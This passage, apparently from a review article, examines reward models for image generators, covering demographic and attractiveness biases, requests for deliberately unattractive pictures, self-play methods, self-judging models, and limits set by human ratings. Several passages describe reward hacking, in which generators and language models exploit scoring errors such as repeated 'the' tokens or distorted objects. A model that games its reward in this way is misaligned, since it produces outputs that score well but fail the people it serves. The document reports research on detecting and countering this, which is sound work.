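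Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward gave White people the highest scores on average, even with unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". With occupation prompts, the reward models tended to give higher scores to the gender that dominates the job in US employment statistics. The team acknowledges that the pictures also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and background, so race and gender may not account for all of the difference in scores.

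Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, used a more controlled but much narrower test. A program made the skin in a picture slightly lighter or darker and changed nothing else. The study used seven versions of each picture, covering 54 pictures generated with Stable Diffusion XL and photographs of 210 real people.

On the generated faces, the LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker skin. Selecting the highest-scoring of four versions shifted the skin tone by 26.1 degrees on a scale that dermatologists use, about one step on the common six-step scale of skin types. On the real faces, the shift was 0.2 degrees, too small to distinguish from zero. By a separate measure, the predictor favoured darker skin on the generated faces but very slightly favoured lighter skin on the real ones.

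The other reward models gave different results. Selection with HPSv2 favoured darker skin by 14.3 degrees on generated faces, but lighter skin by 4.3 degrees on real ones. Selection with PickScore favoured darker skin on both, by 5.2 degrees on generated faces and 3.2 degrees on real ones. ImageReward showed no clear shift on either.

On real photographs, the LAION predictor and PickScore mostly scored the original higher than versions with lighter or darker skin. Changing the lightness of the background instead lowered the scores by about as much, so both models were responding mainly to the editing, whatever part of the picture it affected.

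The study shows that a bias measured on generated faces may not carry over to photographs. This is more reassuring for developers who use a score to filter training photographs than for those who use it as a reward, because a reward model scores only generated pictures during training. If the way a generator renders dark skin raises the score, training can still exploit the bias.

Xu says that the results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. Skin lightness is only one part of how people perceive race, and the test didn't examine hair or facial features. But the matched pictures in the earlier audit were also synthetic, so its rankings may not hold for photographs.

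### Attractive faces

Raters can introduce bias. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces and then rate how attractive each one was. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better image. They did this whether the instructions asked for image quality or aesthetic preference, though the effect was larger for aesthetic preference.

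To see how this could affect a ranking of generators, the team simulated a contest between attractive generated faces and less attractive real ones. The generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points.

The team then used an editing network to vary 40 facial features one at a time. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS, another preference model, but ranked fourth for ImageReward. ImageReward's raters had instructions about matching the prompt, correct shapes and harmlessness, which may explain why attractiveness affected its scores less.

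One weakness is that the same people supplied both the rankings and the attractiveness ratings. A flattering photograph could also make a face look more attractive and be a better photograph. The editing experiment, which doesn't depend on the participants' ratings, supports the same conclusion. Mannering and colleagues also report that generators trained on preferences make faces younger and more feminine, sometimes even when the prompt asks for an unattractive face.

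### When the user asks for an ugly picture

Guo and colleagues tested this kind of conflict more broadly. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Each generator made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. The reward models then chose which of the two better fitted the rewrite. A large vision-language model, which agreed well with human judges ($\kappa$ of 0.80), supplied the correct answers.

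HPSv3 chose correctly in only 38.1% of pairs, usually scoring the prettier picture above the one requested. HPSv2.1 chose correctly in 56.5%, ImageReward in 76.2% and PickScore in 85.1%. CLIP and BLIP, the kinds of network most of these reward models started from, reached 91.3% and 96.5% without any training on preferences. Networks of this type could therefore handle the prompts, and training on preferences seems to have made them worse at recognizing what this user wanted.

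PickScore's much better result suggests that the fault is not inherent in human ratings. PickScore was trained on the choices of people judging pictures for their own prompts, whereas HPSv3's raters were told not to judge only by how well a picture matched the text. That difference could well explain part of the gap, though the models also differ in design and training data.

The same problem appeared with emotions. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, and gave the reward models prompts that described the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the face that matched the prompt higher in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95%.

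HPSv3 also gave low scores to real art. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would rank tenth of twelve entries on HPSv3's own leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, while typical polished AI pictures get 10 to 15. The team also compared 2,928 photographs that were deliberately blurred, grainy or otherwise unconventional with clean generated pictures of the same subjects. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt described the photograph's style.

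Generators trained on such scores can acquire the same tendency. One version of FLUX was trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. About 64% of the time, its pictures from the unusual prompts matched those prompts no better than its ordinary pictures did. It also became worse at drawing angry faces and better at drawing happy ones.

Most people want attractive pictures, so a generator can reasonably make them by default when the prompt leaves the choice open, as it does for the country road. But here the users had said what they wanted, and a default shouldn't override an explicit request. Blur and bad lighting are faults when they happen by accident, but a photographer may also choose them to convey motion or mood. A reward model can distinguish the two cases only if its score depends on what the prompt asked for.

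Serving these users doesn't have to make ordinary pictures worse. Guo and colleagues found that Google's Nano Banana could make both conventionally beautiful pictures and deliberately unattractive ones when asked.

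## Self-play in games and its counterparts in image generation

Disputes over taste arise because the reward for a picture has to come from somebody's judgement. Chess and Go programs can learn without such judgement through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself or its earlier versions, and the rules of the game determine the winner. Researchers have built similar contests for image generators, but these need another way to determine the winner.

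### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, starting with random moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its neural network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move, written $\mathbf{p}$, and a value $v$ between −1 and 1, which is its prediction of the result.

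Before each move, the program searches by simulating many continuations from the current position. It favours moves to which the network assigns high probability, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not yet tried often. It then turns the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. These are usually better than $\mathbf{p}$ because the search has looked ahead.

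The program picks moves for both players in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \ln \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term is small when the network predicts the result well. The second is small when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ from growing too large.

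Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, the search gives them 70%, 20% and 10%, and the network's value for the position is 0.2. The player to move wins. The first term is then $(1 - 0.2)^2$, or 0.64. The second is 0.89, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the search's probabilities. Training therefore raises the network's value for the position and its probability for the first move. The next search uses the improved network, so it finds better moves for the network to learn from.

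The search alone would not be enough, because a program that trained only on its own evaluations could become more and more confident in a wrong one. Here, every finished game tests those evaluations against a result that the network did not determine.

After 700,000 training steps, AlphaZero played 100 games each against Stockfish, the leading chess program, and Elmo, the leading shogi program. It had 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish, and 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo.

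### What the loop relies on

AlphaZero needs exact rules, because its search must work out the position that follows each move. It also needs games that take very little time and effort to play. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and only 64 to train the networks, and nobody had to watch the games. AlphaZero also needs an opponent of about the same strength, since a beginner who only plays grandmasters loses every game and can't tell which moves were less bad. Self-play supplies such an opponent at every stage. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had a stricter rule for choosing this opponent and replaced its best player only when a new version won 55% of their games. Finally, self-play needs every game to end in a result that nobody disputes.

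An image generator has most of what self-play needs, but it lacks an undisputed result like a win or loss in a game. The program can compute exactly how each denoising step changes a picture, it can make thousands of pictures, and its previous version is always available as an opponent.

Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, showed that AlphaZero's method can work without a numerical score, so the lack of one for pictures may not be the obstacle to using it in image generation. They wanted a program that wins quickly and loses slowly, without having to decide how many points a quick win is worth. Their version needs only an ordering, which is a rule for deciding which of any two outcomes is better. The reward for a game is the share of recent games that had a worse outcome. If a win in 11 moves is better than 80 of the last 100 outcomes, its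 reward is 0.8. The same win earns less once the program has improved and such wins are common.

The team tested this on a small game in which two chess kings try to get past each other on a board three squares wide and nine long. A program trained with the ordinary reward for winning struggled to reach perfect play, and at the end of training it still gave up too quickly in lost positions. It learned quickly with a hand-tuned reward. With the reward based on the ordering, it started more slowly because the first games were random, but then also learned quickly. Although this is only one tiny game, it shows that the numbers are unnecessary.

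The rules of the kings' game determine whether a win in 11 moves is better than a win in 15, but no rule determines whether the avenue of poplars (A) is better than the sunset (C). Pairwise comparisons can supply an ordering, but it reflects the preferences of the people who were asked, and if the majority preferences form a cycle, there is no ordering.

### Training AlphaGo on opinions

Karpathy (2024), in *RLHF is just barely RL*, asks what would have happened if DeepMind had trained its Go program, AlphaGo, the way developers train chatbots. People would compare two board positions and choose the one they preferred. A reward model would learn to imitate perhaps 100,000 of these choices, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the model scored highly.

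Karpathy expects that this would not have produced interesting results, for two reasons. People's impressions of a board can be misleading, because the aim is to win, not to have a nice-looking position. The program would also soon find strange positions that the reward model scores highly by accident.

Image researchers follow almost exactly this procedure, but the objection that impressions can mislead is weaker for pictures. Perfect play from a mid-game position would lead to a definite result, so someone who likes Black's position may be wrong. A picture is already finished when the rater sees it, and no later result will show that it was better than another. People's preferences are also much closer to what a developer of image generators wants than a pleasant board is to a win. Some gap remains, because a quick choice may not match a lasting preference.

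The objection about accidental high scores applies fully here. Karpathy describes language models that start answering prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model happens to score it highly. The equivalents in images are the bent tennis rackets and the human body with a bear's head. According to Karpathy, developers can add such examples to the reward model's training data, but the model being trained will then produce others that score highly. Similarly, the Arena team fixed one failure of its generator and then found another.

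Nobody has trained AlphaGo on human ratings, so the argument about Go is a prediction. In the nearest experiment, by Christiano and colleagues, training on human choices could even outdo training on the real score in a driving game, where raters could see progress. In Go, a move's merit may not become visible until fifty moves later. A viewer sees all of a picture at once, so rating images is more like rating the driving game.

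Karpathy thinks that training on human choices helps, mainly because choosing a good output is easier than making one. His example is a poem about paperclips. Most people would struggle to write one but could pick the best of a few candidates. The difference is even larger with pictures, since very few people could paint a country road in the rain, but almost anyone can say which of two such pictures they prefer.

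### When a clear winner is not enough

Self-play can fail even when a game's result is undisputed. In the computer game Tron, two players steer motorcycles that leave walls behind them, and whoever crashes first loses. In the late 1990s, Pablo Funes and colleagues put a version online in which visitors played against small programs. The programs evolved by playing one another. Losers dropped out, and winners were recombined. The best then went to the website, where only those that did well against people stayed.

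Every agent that reached the website had therefore already done well against other agents. Against people, however, Funes found that the agents ranged from very bad to very good. Selection based on games against people improved the system. Funes reports in *Evolution as Learning* that the system as a whole started out worse than 70% of human players and ended up among the best 5%. In *Adapting to the Real Problem*, Funes concludes that self-play alone could not have raised it to that level.

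This conclusion is about one method of self-play, in which the agents were short formulas that received eight distance measurements and didn't search ahead. A program built like AlphaZero might well become unbeatable at Tron without ever playing a person. Even the simpler method produced agents that were strong against other agents. Funes's *Evolving Agents Without Human Intervention* describes a control experiment with no human games, in which the resulting agents scored about 65% against the ones with the best records against people. But nobody could tell from games between agents how they would do against visitors.

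Self-play makes a program good at beating the opponents it meets. AlphaZero's opponents were so strong that it could beat other programs too, while the Tron agents had weaknesses that people exploited but other agents didn't. A generator that regularly beats its earlier versions could have the same problem if the contest rewards something that people don't care about.

Winning may also be the wrong goal. Erdész and Troll trained two opponents for a roguelike video game, one by self-play only and the other first against people and then by self-play. The second learned faster and got a higher Elo rating, but the semi-professional players who tried both preferred the first, which they found less predictable and less frustrating. The rules of the game could determine which opponent was stronger but not which was more fun, and judging fun is much closer to what raters do when they judge pictures.

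### Real or generated?

The oldest contest of this kind for images does have a result that nobody disputes. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the generator plays against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and outputs the probability $D(x)$ that image $x$ is real. It trains to increase the following quantity, and the generator trains to reduce it:

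$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\ln D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\ln(1 - D(x))\big]$$

The program records the source of each image, so no one has to judge whether the discriminator was right. The contest also takes few resources to run, and the generator and discriminator can improve together. But the contest measures how well the generated images pass for images from the collection, not how good they are.

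The best possible discriminator compares how often each kind of picture appears among the real and generated images. If snowy lanes make up 20% of the real images and 10% of the generated ones, it gives a snowy lane a 2/3 probability of being real. The generator can then do better by making more of them. Once all the proportions match, every picture gets 1/2 and neither network can improve. Ordinary denoising training has the same end point. C and D could both pass as real, and the discriminator would not favor either. Human judgement enters only through the choice of real images.

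Researchers now use discriminators as rewards for diffusion and flow models. *AdvDMD* (2026), a method for generators that take only a few steps, trains its discriminator on noisy versions of both reference and generated images, so the discriminator can score the unfinished image at each step. Each step therefore gets its own reward, whereas methods like DDPO give every step in a run the same reward.

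*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses a discriminator as its reward model to counter reward hacking. The discriminator keeps training alongside the generator, with reference images as the good examples. If the generator finds a trick that raises its score, pictures that use the trick soon become examples of what to reject. Human raters compared the method's pictures with those from *Flow-GRPO* and Stable Diffusion 3, and it had win rates of 70.0% for image quality and 72.4% for aesthetics. These results are encouraging, and many others in this field don't come from human raters. However, the reference images determine what counts as good, so the method depends on the taste of whoever selects them.

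### Competing with an earlier version

SPIN-Diffusion, the self-play method of Yuan and colleagues, is closer to AlphaZero in form because a generator competes with its own previous version. The method requires a set of prompts, each with one good example picture. In every round, the previous version makes a picture for each prompt. The new version then learns to make the example more likely and the previous version's picture less likely.

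For each picture, the program measures how much worse the new version is than the previous one at a single denoising step:

$$d(x) = \|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2 - \|x_{t-1} - \mu_{\text{prev}}(x_t, c, t)\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $x_{t-1}$ is the slightly cleaner one, and $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{prev}}$ are the two versions' predictions of it. With $x$ for the example and $x'$ for the previous version's picture, the loss is

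$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(-\beta_t\,(d(x) - d(x'))\big)\big]$$

where $\beta_t$ is a weight and $\ell$ is a function that falls as its input rises, such as $\ln(1+e^{-u})$. With that choice, the loss has the form of Diffusion-DPO, except that the generator's own earlier picture takes the place of the one a rater rejected.

Yuan and colleagues derive this from a game between two players. One learns to tell the examples from the opponent's pictures, and the opponent tries to make pictures that pass as examples. They define the first player's score so that the best opponent for the next round is the newly trained generator. One network can therefore play both parts, and the developer only has to copy its parameters after each round.

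Training stops when the generator produces pictures in the same proportions as the example set. At that point $x$ and $x'$ are statistically alike, so the pull towards one cancels the push away from the other. Yuan and colleagues prove this and count it as a strength, because it means that the method reaches its target. It is also the main difference from AlphaZero, which can keep improving after it has caught up with its previous version, while SPIN-Diffusion has nothing left to learn once it has caught up with its examples.

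Those examples were pictures that Pick-a-Pic users had preferred. Most should be better than what the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, could make, because they came from an improved version of that model and from an early Stable Diffusion XL. Human judgement therefore defines the target before the first round and plays no part afterwards.

Self-play does seem to teach the model more than ordinary fine-tuning on the same pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average PickScore from 21.20 to 21.45 and soon levelled off. Three rounds of SPIN-Diffusion raised it to 22.00, slightly above the 21.89 the team got with Diffusion-DPO, which also learns from the rejected pictures. The third-round model's picture scored higher than the base model's for 79.8% of prompts.

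Learned scorers made all these comparisons. Every model generated five images per prompt, and only the highest-scoring one counted. The team also measured how often each scorer agreed with people on image pairs for 500 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The table lists these agreement rates next to the third version's win rates against Diffusion-DPO, all in percent.

| Scorer | Agreement with people's choices | Win rate against Diffusion-DPO |
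|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 74.1 | 62.4 |
| ImageReward | 62.0 | 55.8 |
| HPS | 61.5 | 56.2 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 51.9 | 86.8 |

SPIN-Diffusion's win rate is by far the highest on the scorer that matched human preferences barely more often than chance. The other three scorers also favour it, but by a much smaller margin, and human raters could have preferred either model's images.

### A judge for every match

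Another approach keeps the matches but uses a judge to decide them. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024), a model produces several outputs for the same task. A judge compares every pair, and each output's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This is much like the reward in the kings' game, except that a judge's opinion replaces the rule for ordering outcomes.

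Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, state the goal as a formula. If $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers an output of model $\pi$ to one of model $\pi'$, the aim is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

$\pi^*$ is the model that does best against whichever rival beats it most often. No rival can beat it more than half the time. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Finding one normally takes two players, but Swamy and colleagues prove that a single model playing against itself is enough. The game is symmetric, so two identical copies trained the same way would stay identical.

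The definition doesn't require a score for each output, so it also works when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to the snowy lane (B), B to C, and C to A, each time by 60 to 40. A generator currently makes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of its comparisons, B wins 46% and C wins 54%. C gets the highest reward because it beats A, the most common picture, so training makes C more frequent. B then wins more often, because it beats C. The only mixture in which no picture has an advantage is one third of each.

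The proportions could keep cycling without settling. Swamy and colleagues prove only that the average over all of training approaches the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues have the model compete with a mixture of itself and the base model, and prove for a simplified setting that the latest version then approaches the equilibrium too. Their game includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, which, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, also ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium.

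In an example from Munos and colleagues, applied here to the roads, one group of people prefers B to A, a second prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B. Each group has no opinion on the other pairs and picks at random. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a reward model gives A a slightly higher score than B or C, and a generator that maximizes the score makes only A. The equilibrium is 34% A, 34% B and 32% C. A small change in the size of the groups would change these shares slightly, but it could make the reward-maximizing generator switch entirely to another picture.

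Playing for the equilibrium doesn't prevent the bland compromise, however. In the earlier example, C was nobody's favourite but beat every other road two to one. A generator that makes only C never loses to any rival on average, so C alone is the equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues note that whenever a single reward explains the preferences, their solution is the same as maximizing that reward. Self-play over preferences prevents a tiny difference in scores from deciding everything, but an image that a solid majority prefers to each alternative still wins every time.

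Human judgement enters this kind of self-play in every match. The judge may be a person, a model trained on people's choices, or a general model asked to compare the outputs. For images, the judge would almost have to be a model, since a group of 24 pictures contains 276 pairs. Munos and colleagues hope that working directly with preferences may help avoid reward hacking, but a generator could learn to exploit the errors of a learned judge too.

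The evidence so far comes from other fields. Swamy and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks, where it learned from fewer samples than methods with a reward model. Munos and colleagues tested theirs on text summarization, with another language model as the final judge. How much either method would improve an image generator is an open question.

### Generators that judge their own pictures

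Unified multimodal models can both make pictures and answer questions about them, and they are often better at recognising a mistake than at avoiding it. *SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to let such a model train itself.

The model, called Bagel, first makes pictures for a set of prompts. A separate program marks out the objects. The part of Bagel that understands images then scores each relevant region from −1 to 1, with a written reason, and gives the whole picture a score that the program converts to a number between 0 and 1. This part stays frozen, so training can't make it more lenient. The part that generates images trains on its own pictures with the loss

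$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha R + \lambda_c)\,\big(v_\theta - (\epsilon - x_0)\big)^2\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the score of the whole picture, $R$ is the score of the region, $x_0$ is the picture, and $\lambda_c$ is 0.5. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8. A good region with a score of 0.5 then gets a weight of 0.9, and the generator learns to imitate it. A badly distorted region with a score of −0.9 gets −0.22, and the generator learns to avoid it. A mediocre region with −0.5 still gets a weight of 0.1, so the generator goes on imitating it a little.

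According to the paper's summary, this raised Bagel's score on T2I-CompBench, a test of prompts with several objects and attributes, from 82.18 to 88.37. But Bagel reasoned in writing before drawing only for the higher score. With the same mode used before and after training, the score rose from 82.18 to 86.55 without reasoning and from 84.46 to 88.37 with it. On another test, with prompts that require reasoning, the score rose from 43.82 to 46.75. More than half of that gain also appeared when the team trained Bagel on its own pictures without any scores.

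Jin and colleagues also tried outside judges. When the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL replaced Bagel as the judge, the score on T2I-CompBench was 88.01, compared with 88.37. The difference is too small to show that Bagel is the better judge, but it is surprising that the much larger model did no better. No human raters took part in the comparison, and the final grades also came from Qwen2.5-VL models, so the test should, if anything, have favoured the outside judge.

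Human judgement enters through the instructions that the researchers wrote for the judge. For instance, the judge must penalise distorted objects heavily, because people readily notice distortion. When a prompt leaves the composition open, as "a picture of a tree" does, the judge must keep the score for the whole picture in a neutral range. The country road prompt also leaves the composition open, so Bagel's scores would do little to distinguish the four road images.

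Two methods from 2026 do without grades. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) trains a unified model from text prompts alone, with no images from outside. The model makes a picture, and its understanding part then works out how probable each word of the prompt is, given that picture. *Read It Back* (2026) uses the same idea in a reward called Self-SpectraReward, partly because the grades that a model gives when asked directly are noisy and depend on how strict it happens to be. In its basic form, such a reward is

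$$\ln p(c \mid x_0) = \sum_k \ln p(c_k \mid c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}, x_0)$$

where $c_k$ is the $k$-th word of the prompt. If the prompt asks for four bicycles and the picture shows four, the word "four" might have a probability of 0.9 and contribute −0.1 to the reward. If the picture shows five, the probability might be 0.1 and the contribution −2.3.

No one rates anything in this kind of training. The human contribution comes earlier, in the captions and other texts from which the model learned how people describe pictures. The model can use this knowledge to check whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for, but that check doesn't measure quality. All four pictures of roads would probably get high rewards, with D's somewhat lower because its road is hard to find. Training on this reward alone would therefore favour roads that are easy to recognise, even for users who like D best.

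## Whether raters' judgement limits what the generator can achieve

AlphaZero could find strategies that no human player had thought of, because it was rewarded for winning, whether or not people approved of its moves. A generator trained on ratings is rewarded for people's approval. David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that such rewards limit how good a system can become.

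### The argument for a ceiling

The argument appears in a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. It concerns rewards that come from "human prejudgement". An expert looks at what a system proposes, such as health advice or a scientific experiment, and decides whether it is good before anyone has seen the consequences. Silver and Sutton write that this usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system can't discover better strategies that the rater underappreciates. Applied to pictures, the argument runs as follows:

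1. The reward records only what raters approve of.
2. A quality that raters fail to appreciate therefore earns nothing.
3. The best possible pictures have some qualities of that kind.
4. So training on ratings can't lead to the best possible pictures.

Impressionism seems to illustrate how raters' judgement can limit a generator. Critics mocked the first Impressionist exhibition in 1874, and a generator trained on the Paris public's ratings that year would probably have learned to avoid visible brushstrokes.

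### Recognising and making

By this argument, the limit is the quality that raters can appreciate, which is far above what most of them can make. Thousands of their choices could therefore train a generator to paint better than any of its raters. Karpathy used the same difference between judging and making to explain why training on human choices helps at all.

Training can reward a quality that only a minority of raters appreciate. Suppose 10% of raters notice a subtlety in the rainy road (D) and always choose D over the sunset (C). If the other 90% have no preference and pick at random, D wins 10% plus 45%, or 55%, of the comparisons. About 400 choices are enough to distinguish that from an even split with reasonable confidence.

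The result changes if the other 90% like bright colours and pick C 60% of the time. D then wins only 46% of comparisons (10% plus 36%), and training moves the generator away from it. Raters therefore do little harm by overlooking a quality, but they can do a lot if something they do notice counts against images that have it, as visible brushstrokes did in 1874.

### Pictures nobody set out to make

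In interactive evolution, a person chooses among generated pictures, the program makes variations on the chosen ones, and the person chooses again. It is a good test of how much someone can achieve by choosing pictures they couldn't have made themselves.

Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, described a system in which each picture comes from a formula that turns a pixel's coordinates into a colour. The program starts with short random formulas and displays 20 to 40 pictures at a time. The user picks one or two, and the program alters their formulas at random, for example by swapping one function for another or by putting the whole formula inside a new one. Interesting images often took 10 to 40 rounds, by which time the formulas could be several lines long and users had usually given up trying to understand them. Sims reports that "completely unexpected kinds of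 images have emerged", though this is the inventor's impression, not a user study result. Sims also proposed saving users' choices and building a system that would learn from them what makes an image visually successful, which is in effect a reward model.

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, let strangers evolve images together. Anyone could publish an image, and anyone else could continue evolving it. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) counted over 7,500 published images after three years, many of them recognisable as faces, animals or landscapes. The average image took 151 rounds of choices, spread over a chain of about ten earlier images. One person normally has the patience for only about 20 rounds, but 98% of the 763 images in the top-rated category took more than that.

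Each top-rated image had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, so about 37% of top-rated images had a top-rated parent. A program that bred only from top-rated images would have missed the rest. However, an image needed at least three ratings to count as top-rated, and the average image had 1.37, so some of the other parents may have been good images that few people had rated.

Picbreeder's visitors produced images beyond anything they had planned, but Secretan and colleagues say the system is no match for expert practitioners. The small networks that drew the images may partly explain this, so the experiment doesn't show where the visitors' judgement would have stopped being useful.

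Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a fixed target could replace the visitors' free choice. They ran the same algorithm again, but rewarded candidates for resembling one of six Picbreeder images. Each run could last up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

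| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The images that evolved into the skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors kept these images because they liked them, but a reward for resembling a skull didn't favour them. Woolley and Stanley conclude that the program failed because of the target itself, which doesn't reward the images that lead to it.

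The comparison favours Picbreeder's visitors, who never had to find that particular skull and could stop at anything interesting. Woolley and Stanley say that a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch. Their result is a good argument against rewarding resemblance to a finished picture, but a weaker one against reward models, which could give a good picture of a doughnut a high score. Still, a reward model usually stays fixed during training, while a visitor who sees an unexpected pair of eyes can decide to look for faces.

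Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues repeated Picbreeder with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge in place of the visitors (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). They measured how widely each collection of images spreads. A network turns every image into a list of numbers, a program picks 100 images that are far apart, and the score is the distance needed to reach all the other images from those 100. They also calculated the score from written captions to measure variety of subject. In one version, the judge received one of 1,000 invented personalities at the start of each session.

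| Who chose | Spread of images | Spread of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder's visitors | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Gemini | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |

Without personalities, Gemini's images were hardly more varied than random ones, although more of them showed something recognisable. Gemini also repeatedly gave high ratings to similar images. Earle and colleagues' project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, shows a run in which every image on the top-rated board was a soda can lid with a perfect rating of 5. The human baseline is a single collection made by many people, so the difference may come as much from the variety of Picbreeder's visitors as from their being human. The improvement with 1,000 personalities supports that explanation. It suggests that a single fixed judge could impose a limit on a generator well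 below what a varied group of people can recognise.

### When a viewer's reaction is the result

Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure consequences, and these can include human feedback. A user's report that a cake was tasty qualifies because the user has eaten the cake, whereas an expert who only reads the recipe is prejudging it. Their examples of usable signals also include likes, sales and pleasure.

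Someone who types a prompt and picks the picture they like best is judging the result directly. If the picture's purpose was to please that person at that moment, they can't have passed over a better one by failing to appreciate it, so the premise that the best pictures have unappreciated qualities is false in this case.

Training reintroduces some prejudgement, because a reward model predicts how raters would react to pictures that nobody has looked at. New ratings can correct its mistakes, so the limit here is the model's predictions rather than the raters' judgement.

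Raters often judge a picture within seconds, but someone may look at it on a wall for years, and their opinion may change. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), by Meskin, Phelan, Moore and Kieran, describes an experiment in which students liked works by Thomas Kinkade, a popular painter of glowing cottages, less after seeing them more often. Their liking for works by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais did not drop in this way. People could similarly come to like C less and D more over time, and a quick comparison wouldn't reveal this. None of the large rating datasets described earlier includes follow-up ratings from people who have lived with a picture.

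People can also change what they like on purpose. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz describes taste as a continuing process in which we sometimes decide to like something, learn how to look at it, and then come to like it or don't. Lantz also objects that rating an image file without its context misses most of what art is about. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review, gives this some support, reporting that background information increases non-experts' understanding of a work and their interest in it more than their pleasure. A rating without context may therefore measure immediate pleasure fairly well but be a poor guide to how interesting a picture could become.

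The rater may also be the wrong person to judge the picture. A lay rater who judges pictures meant for experts has to guess how experts would respond to them.

### Experts and other viewers

Hume would have trusted qualified judges over a crowd, but there is little evidence on whether the two groups would choose different generated pictures. *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting* (Qin, Chai and Zhong, 2026) compared 60 professionals trained in ink painting with 60 people who had no art training. Neither group knew which works were AI-generated. On a 100-point scale, the two groups gave the generated works similar average scores for expressiveness, 65.5 from the professionals and 65.0 from the others. The professionals gave them a lower average score for cultural authenticity, 38.6 compared with 50.2.

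The reported gap in innovativeness between generated and traditional works is more than seven standard deviations, which is implausibly large for ratings of art, so these numbers may be unreliable. Even if the averages are right, they don't show that lay ratings would train a worse generator. If every professional scored each generated painting 12 points lower than the lay viewers did, both groups would still prefer the same painting from any pair of generated ones. Lay judgement would limit the generator only if the two groups ranked the generated paintings differently, and the averages don't show whether they did.

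A much larger test also leaves the question open. In the AI Art Turing Test, which a blog ran in 2024, 11,123 people guessed which of 50 pictures were AI-generated and named a favourite. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Beauty Is Human* that self-described art experts guessed right 67% of the time, compared with 59% for people with no knowledge of art. But nobody asked the experts to judge the pictures' quality, which is a different skill from recognising whether a picture is AI-generated.

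Of all the respondents who judged their own favourite, 56% had chosen an AI-generated picture, and 26 of the 50 pictures were AI-generated. The generated pictures therefore did about as well as well-regarded human works, at least when viewed on a screen. People who make AI art had submitted the generated pictures, and the organiser had removed those with obvious defects, so the result reflects human selection as well as what the generators had learned.

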